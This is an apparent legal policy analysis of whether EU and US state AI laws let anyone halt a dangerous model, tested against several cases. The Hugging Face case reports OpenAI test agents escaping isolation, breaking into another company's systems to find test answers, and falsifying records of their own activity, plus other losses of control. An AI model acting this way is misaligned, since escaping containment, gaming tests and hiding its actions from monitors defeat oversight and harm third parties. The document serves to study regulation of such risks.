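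In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. It had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission asked, too, about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

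The Commission may next open a formal investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not asked either company to restrict or withdraw a model over these incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what a model does during a company's internal tests.

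### Disagreement about the strength of the power

Christoph counts the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. One body enforces the rules for the whole EU, which avoids the delays and inconsistencies of data protection law, where 27 countries have their own authorities. He estimates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

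CCIA Europe thinks the Commission has gone too far, especially on interim measures and near-unlimited access to models. These powers would burden its members, but the legal argument about interim measures does not depend on their interests. The complaint about access is less persuasive, because Article 92 already allows access through "further appropriate technical means" and evaluators who saw only what ordinary customers see could miss dangers that safeguards normally hide.

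Other critics worry that the Commission will not use its powers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers declare about their own models, such as how much computing power they used, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

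That may be difficult with the AI Office's current staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and says even fewer independent experts are qualified to test the most advanced models. An earlier report by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly supports both views. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months, and that companies took the rules more seriously as a result. But none of those cases led to a fine in the first year. A similar pace would be far too slow for a dangerous model already in use, so the disputed power to order interim measures may matter more than the fines.

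## Publishing and reporting without a power to halt: California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. None of the three lets an official order a developer to stop a model. But if a developer's own plan commits it to stopping a model and the developer fails to do so, the state's Attorney General can sue. New York briefly had a signed law that also banned the release of dangerous models, but the state dropped that ban in March 2026.

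### What developers must publish in California

SB 53 calls the plan a "frontier AI framework". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must write the framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

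- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of outside testers. It must explain which thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". SB 53 mentions internal use separately because a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party. Otherwise, a developer could use a dangerous model internally without having to explain how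 it decided to do so.

SB 53 does not set a maximum acceptable risk for these decisions. If a developer writes that a committee considers the test results before each release, the law does not require the committee to refuse a release at any particular level of danger. The framework must also cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the response could be a shutdown, a new filter or a warning to customers. SB 53 has no equivalent to the provision in SB 1047 that would have required developers to describe the conditions for a full shutdown.

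A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give a justification.

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can publish all this on the day of the release, so officials and the public may have no time to object beforehand.

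Large frontier developers confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
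- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last kind does not require harm to anyone, and it excludes deception that the developer deliberately provoked in a test. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the thieves had not yet used them to hurt anyone. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged other companies' computers, the developer would have to report it only if someone was hurt, the damage exceeded $1 billion, or the model had used unprovoked deception of this kind.

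Criminals who use a model to break into a few hospital networks might not trigger a report either. The law's cyberattack category covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the criminals may be directing the model step by step. The damage would also have to reach the catastrophic threshold.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, which may not receive the report until two weeks later.

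### What the Office of Emergency Services can do with a report

The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers. It can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From January 2027, it must also produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents.

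SB 53 gives the office no power to halt a model, restrict its use, require a repair or demand further details about an incident. A developer's report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend the report. The public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law.

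The office could still prompt a halt by alerting an agency with stronger powers. If a report described a model attacking a power grid, the office could forward it to the federal government the same day. But any order to stop the model would need a basis in another law.

### The ban New York passed in June 2025

The RAISE Act originally contained a duty to stop. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

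The bill defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The ban would therefore also have stopped a developer from using a dangerously risky model in its own work. Like SB 1047's release ban, it would probably have continued to apply after launch, because continuing to offer a model was also deployment.

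If a human used the model to cause harm, that harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and a better design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The Attorney General could have enforced the ban in court and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also expressly allowed injunctions, so a judge could have ordered a developer to withdraw a model. No agency could have ordered a withdrawal alone, and the bill did not require developers to build a shutdown capability.

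The 2025 bill also required developers to report some events even if nobody had been hurt. They had to report the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of their controls or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These reports would have gone to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency services division within 72 hours.

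### Why New York dropped it

Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, presented it as a set of modest safeguards. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported Gounardes's view that the bill kept safeguards while leaving room for innovation. Critics argued that it could slow innovation and split national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

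In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". California had already enacted SB 53 by then. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, New York's amendments adopted most of SB 53's definitions and duties, and SB 53 has no deployment ban.

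Hochul's objection has some merit as applied to the ban. The bill did not explain how likely a critical harm had to be before the risk became "unreasonable", and a developer could have learned the answer only when a court ruled against it. Lawmakers could have made the test more specific, for example by listing capabilities that a developer must not release without certain safeguards. Instead, they removed the ban, along with the Attorney General's express right to seek an injunction.

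The ban may technically have been in force for about a week, because the original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, shortly before Hochul signed the amendments that postponed it.

CSIS sees a wider pattern in which the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice have become law. Such laws are easier to pass and to follow, but they mostly require what careful companies were already doing. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them did so consistently.

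### What remains of the RAISE Act

The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework on the same ten subjects as California's. New York requires slightly more explanation, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's Attorney General would therefore have a better argument against a framework that covered incident response in one vague sentence.

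New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so developers no longer have to report stolen weights unless someone gets hurt. But they must report incidents sooner than in California, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or knowing enough to reasonably believe so. If a developer lost control of a model on March 1, 2027, and learned the same day that someone had been injured, it would have to report to New York by March 4 and to California by March 16. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

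According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and receive developers' reports instead of the Attorney General. The office must consider forwarding incident reports to the Attorney General where appropriate, and it can share them with other government bodies. When deciding whether to share a report, it can consider how severe the incident was and whether the danger continues.

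Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, the New York office can write rules to implement the act. It can consider requiring more reporting or publication, such as follow-up information after an incident or direct delivery of the frameworks. It could then learn much more about a dangerous model than California's office can. But the act contains no duty to halt a model, so a rule that let the office order shutdowns would probably exceed its authority.

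New York prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and its contact people. The office can ask for other information, but the act does not let it reject a statement because the model is unsafe. After notice and a hearing, a company that files nothing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year). It must also pay its share of the office's costs.

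### Illinois and its independent audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. The law closely follows California's and New York's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can sue. Illinois also has New York's rule against operating without a disclosure statement, with the same daily penalty.

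Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers in New York and California had tried and failed to include one. CSIS reports that an audit duty in an early version of the RAISE Act met fierce opposition, and that California added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it.

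The audits begin in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require security measures, such as a ban on copying or removing documents.

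The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. If the developer had committed in its framework to suspend a model after a certain test result, but did nothing when that result occurred, the auditor would have to describe and explain the departure, if material, and give the developer's reasons. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

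An auditor cannot stop a model and does not have to decide whether it is safe. If the framework allows a risky release, the auditor could still find full compliance. With yearly audits, the auditor may also discover a broken promise many months after the danger began. An audit is mainly useful as evidence for the Attorney General, who may otherwise have to rely on what the company discloses or an employee reveals.

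### Suing a company that breaks its own framework

All three laws make a large frontier developer liable if it fails to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary commitment in that framework to halt a model can become legally binding.

For example, a developer might write in its framework that it will suspend public access to a model if the model can give expert-level help with biological weapons and users can get around its safeguards. Suppose outside researchers then show that a simple trick defeats the safeguards, and managers keep the model online during a six-week repair. The company has then broken its framework, even if nobody has been hurt, and the Attorney General can sue.

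The Attorney General first has to learn of the violation. This example involves no critical safety incident, so the company doesn't have to report it, but an employee might tell the Attorney General. California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. New York's amended RAISE Act has no such protection. All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that publicly claimed to be following its framework would risk a further violation.

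The remedies in the laws themselves are mostly money:

| Law | Maximum civil penalty | Injunction to stop a model mentioned in the law |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
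| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |

A penalty of $1 million is small for these companies. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for this group, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. If the company in the example earned more than $1 million from the model during the six weeks, it could pay the maximum penalty for one violation and still keep some of that money.

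The total could be much higher if a court counted each day as a separate violation, which none of the laws rules out. The maximum penalty for thirty days would then be $30 million in California and $88 million in New York or Illinois. But New York and Illinois expressly set a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements and none for failing to follow a framework. A company could therefore argue that lawmakers did not intend daily penalties for framework violations.

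SB 53 mentions injunctions only as a way to protect employees from retaliation. An Attorney General would have to rely on another law to have a model stopped. All three statutes allow this because they preserve rights and remedies under existing law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* already seeks an injunction against OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the Attorney General could argue that violating a framework is one of them.

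New York's Attorney General might find this harder. A developer could point out that the legislature deleted an express right to an injunction and argue that it wanted penalties to be the only remedy. The Attorney General could reply that it also kept the clause preserving other remedies.

Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, but the penalty for breaking one has no separate starting date, and the definition of a framework is broad enough to include one written for California. The Attorney General could therefore try to enforce such a framework in 2027, although a court might find it odd to punish a company for breaking a document that Illinois did not yet require.

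### When the framework promises no halt

A developer that keeps a dangerous model running does not violate its framework if the framework contains no promise to halt. The Attorney General could still sue if the developer had failed to report an incident or had misled the public about the risk. Otherwise the case would have to rest on general law, such as public nuisance.

SB 53 has no general duty of care to fill this gap. The legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections do not require it. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, so a court could have judged a developer's conduct even where the developer's protocol did not address it.

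The laws also make firm promises riskier than vague ones. A company can face a penalty for breaking a promise such as "we will suspend the model", so lawyers will tend to prefer wording that is hard to breach, such as "we may consider restricting access". A company can also weaken a firm promise later, since the laws require it to publish and justify the change but not to obtain anyone's approval. Because the laws allow 30 days for publication, a developer could rewrite its halt condition on the day a model met it, keep the model running and publish the new version a month later. An Attorney General could argue that the published framework remained binding until then, but the laws are unclear on this point.

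Developers do face some pressure to make commitments, since customers, employees and investors may object to a framework that contains none. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have also promised to hold back, restrict or withdraw a model with unacceptable risks. If such a company includes that promise in a single framework for Europe and California, California's Attorney General can enforce the promise, even though California law did not require it.

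### Deployers and companies that adapt models

A company that only uses a frontier model has no duties under these laws. If the loan assistant in the running example started rejecting almost every applicant over 60, none of the three would require the bank to suspend, repair or report it. The model's developer would probably have nothing to report either, because unfair loan decisions are not a critical safety incident. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, would still apply.

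The bank can voluntarily report a critical safety incident, since all three states must accept reports from the public. But officials must review only the reports from developers and "may" review those from the public, so a warning from a bank or hospital that noticed a danger first could go unread.

The software firm that built the assistant is usually in the same position as the bank. It might become a frontier developer if it retrained the model heavily enough, and Cooley advises companies to check this if they fine-tune or otherwise modify frontier models. The three laws do not make clear whether a firm that makes a small change to someone else's model must count the original training towards the computing threshold. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the firm need not count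 it, but Illinois leaves those words out of its definition.

A company that trains a frontier model but has no more than $500 million in revenue must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. But the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would not face them.

### Whether American law can halt a deployed model

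The three state AI laws provide almost no legal means of halting a harmful model once it is in use. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, and none of the enacted laws lets an agency order a halt. The exception is New York's 2025 text, under which a court could have ordered a developer to stop deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

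The claim is too strong for American law as a whole. The federal directive of June 2026 used export law to cut off non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, with no state involved. And because the state laws preserve existing remedies, a judge could stop a deployed model under general state law, even if its developer had promised nothing in its framework. To get such an order, an Attorney General would first have to show that the developer had probably broken one of those general laws, which lawmakers did not write with AI models in mind.

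## Four cases tested against the laws

In the first case, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. No AI law clearly required OpenAI to stop the models involved or authorized an official to order a stop. The other three cases are invented: a biased hiring tool whose fault lies in another company's model, an open-weight model with thousands of copies, and a company's AI assistant that two sets of authorities supervise. They are set in 2028, when the EU's high-risk rules will apply. The questions in each case are who must stop the AI, who can order a stop, and who only learns of the problem.

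### Case 1: the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They got into five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on the other models, datasets and applications its customers use.

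OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it did not stop it. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the company says it found out from Hugging Face days later. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that by then the threat was over and the FBI already knew.

A duty to stop that begins only when a company knows of a danger would have made no difference here. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping. The duty in Article 20 of the AI Act begins when a company has reason to think something is wrong, so a duty worded that way might have started before the attack. Article 20 itself, though, covers high-risk systems, not experimental models.

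No EU official could have ordered a halt that month either, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. California's Attorney General would have needed a court order and would have had only two and a half days to get it.

### The dispute over unreleased models

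The AI Act's rules for models apply to those on the EU market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches that market. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Euronews set out the main arguments in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarised.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considers it a stretch to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected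 customers in the EU.

Scannell's reading fits the text better. The Act's rules for models apply when a model is supplied in the EU, and breaking into a European customer's dataset is not a form of supply. The Act's coverage of some tests in real-world conditions hardly supports the Commission's reading, because OpenAI meant to run these tests in isolation. That reading would also give the Commission power only after the isolation had failed, although checking the isolation beforehand would be more useful.

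*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, makes a narrower argument that avoids some of these problems. LawAI notes that an internal model OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack, but that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes, so Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident under the Act, and a proper report would then have to describe the internal model too.

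According to LawAI, some legal scholars go further and think the Act binds a developer from its first day of work on any model it means to supply in the EU, although nobody can enforce the rules until the launch. Even this view would not cover a model that its developer plans to keep internal. If the next break-in involves only internal models, LawAI's argument about Sol will not help, and the Commission will have to rely on its comparison with the virus.

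If a court accepted that comparison, the Commission could ask OpenAI to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. All three measures concern supply, so the Commission could restrict Sol, but the measures would have no effect on the internal model, which nobody supplies to anyone. Only a request for mitigation, such as better isolation, would affect the internal model, and the Commission would have to evaluate the model before making one.

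### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, though the AI Act may not have required it to. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, because lawmakers wrote the definition before they added the rules on models.

LawAI finds that only one part of the definition could plausibly apply, serious harm to property. Nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and no known facts point to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. On a literal reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident.

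The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. Neither document binds a court. The guidelines mention a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so a breach can evidently include an attack by the model itself. LawAI finds this persuasive because reporting is meant to tell the AI Office about dangers it could not otherwise see.

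OpenAI has not reported every incident of this kind. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" quite narrowly.

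California's SB 53 probably did not require a report either. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also has a reporting category for models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring. LawAI says that some of the agents falsified the records of their own activity, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so there is an argument for a report. But OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge with confidence. It is also unclear from public data whether the internal model's training exceeded 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under SB 53.

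California may change this. Executive Order N-9-26 asks a state agency to recommend amendments, including a new definition of the incidents that developers must report. LawAI proposes that developers report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, and any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. The duty would cover a frontier developer's foundation models of any size. Under the proposal, the Office of Emergency Services could demand records and testimony and examine the systems involved, but LawAI does not propose a power to order a halt.

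### Officials who could only ask questions

The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and did not ask them to halt a model. Anthropic received a request because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Act's scientific panel on October 9 that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel's experts warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

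American officials were asking similar questions. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting California's, OpenAI faced at least four sets of investigators. Of these, only the Commission might have been able to halt a model by its own order under the laws compared here.

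### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI halted some of its work twice, in August and in September, and both times it made the decision itself.

On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework required. Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its AI development for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause at the Critical level. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had played no part, had made its new safeguards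 more urgent but had not directly prompted them.

The September pause followed another escape on September 20, when an agent in a training run reached the public internet, which OpenAI had assumed it could not do. The company stopped that run and then "decided to pause" all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI said that it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards and that it expected to pause again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

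No statute directly required either pause. The AI Act's duties to stop apply to banned practices now and will apply to high-risk systems later, but an unreleased model in training is neither. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to reduce that risk, but it doesn't mention halting, and the lawyers dispute whether it applies to unreleased models. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect.

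SB 53 could have required the August pause indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If OpenAI's framework under that law includes the promise to pause at the Critical level, the company would have broken California law by continuing. OpenAI would still have chosen the threshold, written the promise and decided whether Astra had reached the level. The law could have required a pause in September only if the framework also promised one after a failure of isolation. OpenAI's promise under the EU's Code of Practice, to continue development only while it judges the risks acceptable, could also have called for a pause, but it is voluntary.

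### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The title page does not cite SB 53.

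California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He also claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies are part of its SB 53 framework, the state could try to cite the alleged breach as an unlawful practice. According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

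An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. He also asks for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They would be much higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled.

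The court orders matter more, because a judge could forbid OpenAI to test certain models until it can contain them. That would be the closest thing to an official halt to result from the July attack. But Bonta sued four months after the attack and must still prove his case. The laws he is suing under also don't define when an AI model is too dangerous to run, so the judge would have to decide that.

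### Case 2: a biased hiring tool

In March 2028 a supermarket chain notices that its hiring tool puts almost everyone who has taken parental leave at the bottom of the list. A small firm built the tool on a large developer's general-purpose model. The AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so its duties apply to the supermarket and the firm.

In practice, the supermarket must act first because it has seen the problem. It has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger applicants' fundamental rights, so it must suspend the tool and inform the firm and the national authority. It can go back to reading applications by hand the same afternoon. If the employer were a city council, the authority might already know something about the tool, because public bodies and certain other deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and send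 the authority the results. This duty applies from December 2, 2027, and deployers must update the assessment if relevant elements change, according to Uuk.

The firm must then find the cause and correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool. Suppose its tests show that the underlying model treats any gap in a career as a sign of poor performance. The firm can't retrain somebody else's model, but it could, for example, remove employment dates before applications reach the model, or switch to a different model. If neither works, it must disable the tool, and all its customers lose it.

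The developer has no comparable duty and does not have to remove the bias. Articles 53 to 55 do not require its model to be fair to job applicants. But the developer must give firms that build on the model up-to-date information about the model's limitations, so it may have to add a warning to its documentation once it learns of the bias.

Requiring the developer to stop the model to protect job applicants would be disproportionate, because thousands of products might depend on it, most of which have nothing to do with hiring. A duty to correct the model, or at least to alert other makers of hiring tools directly, would be easier to justify. Without such a duty, a second firm could sell a tool with the same bias until one of its own customers noticed.

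The national authority can order the supermarket to stop using the tool and the firm to correct or withdraw it. It cannot order the developer to do anything, so it has to ask the Commission for help with the model. The firm can also complain to the AI Office, but only about a breach of Articles 53 to 55. It could validly complain that the developer never told it about this limitation, but probably not that the model is biased.

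The supermarket and the firm must each act without waiting for the other or for an official, so applicants are fairly well protected once somebody notices the harm, although the model itself may stay unchanged.

In California, New York or Illinois, the applicants would have to rely on discrimination law, because the state AI laws cover neither biased hiring nor biased lending. For now, an applicant in the EU is in much the same position, because Articles 20 and 26 do not apply before December 2027.

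### Case 3: an open-weight model with thousands of copies

A developer publishes a model's weights in 2027. A year later, researchers discover that the model can help people with little training break into hospital networks. By then thousands of people have downloaded it, and some have shared copies.

The developer can still act, but only on what it controls. The Commission can ask it to stop offering downloads in the EU, shut off any copies it runs for EU customers and publish a safer version. People who want the dangerous version will keep the old file. Delivering the request to a developer outside the EU could be awkward, because providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk do not need a representative in the EU. This model might well count as a systemic risk, though, and its developer would then need one.

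Whether anyone can receive an order about the other copies depends on who holds them:

- A firm that sells a product built on the model is the provider of an AI system. A national authority can order it to correct or withdraw the product if it breaks the Act, or if it is a high-risk system that is dangerous despite complying.
- A business that runs a copy for its own staff under its own name is both provider and deployer, so an authority can address it in either role under the same conditions.
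- A website that hosts the weights may have no role under the AI Act. An authority can have online content about a dangerous product removed under the general product rules, but it isn't clear that a bare set of weights is a product in this sense.
- A person who runs the model at home for private purposes has no role either, and no authority can use the Act to order that person to stop.
- A company outside the EU that neither supplies the model there nor uses it there is out of reach.

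An authority would also have to find everyone who has a copy. Nobody has to keep a register of downloads, and the developer has no record of copies passed from one person to another. Someone willing to attack a hospital is also unlikely to obey an order about their software. The police could arrest them for the attack, but only under criminal law and probably after the damage was done.

American law places duties on even fewer parties. Under the three state laws, only the developer has any. It must report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but it can't see what strangers do with their copies of an open model and may learn of an attack from the news. A promise in its framework to "suspend access" to a dangerous model would be hard to keep once the weights were public, so a careful lawyer would leave it out for open models.

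Only the decision to publish the weights could have controlled every copy, and under all the laws now in force, the developer makes that decision. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the developer would still have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable.

### Case 4: a company assistant under two supervisors

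A software company trains a general-purpose model and uses it to build an assistant that rates employees' performance. The company's subsidiaries and 300 outside customers use the assistant. In 2028 a customer in Lyon discovers that the assistant marks down everyone who works part-time.

Rating employees is a high-risk use, so all these companies have duties. The customer in Lyon must suspend the assistant, and a subsidiary on the same street must do so too once it has reason to expect the same risk. The software company must correct or disable the assistant for everyone.

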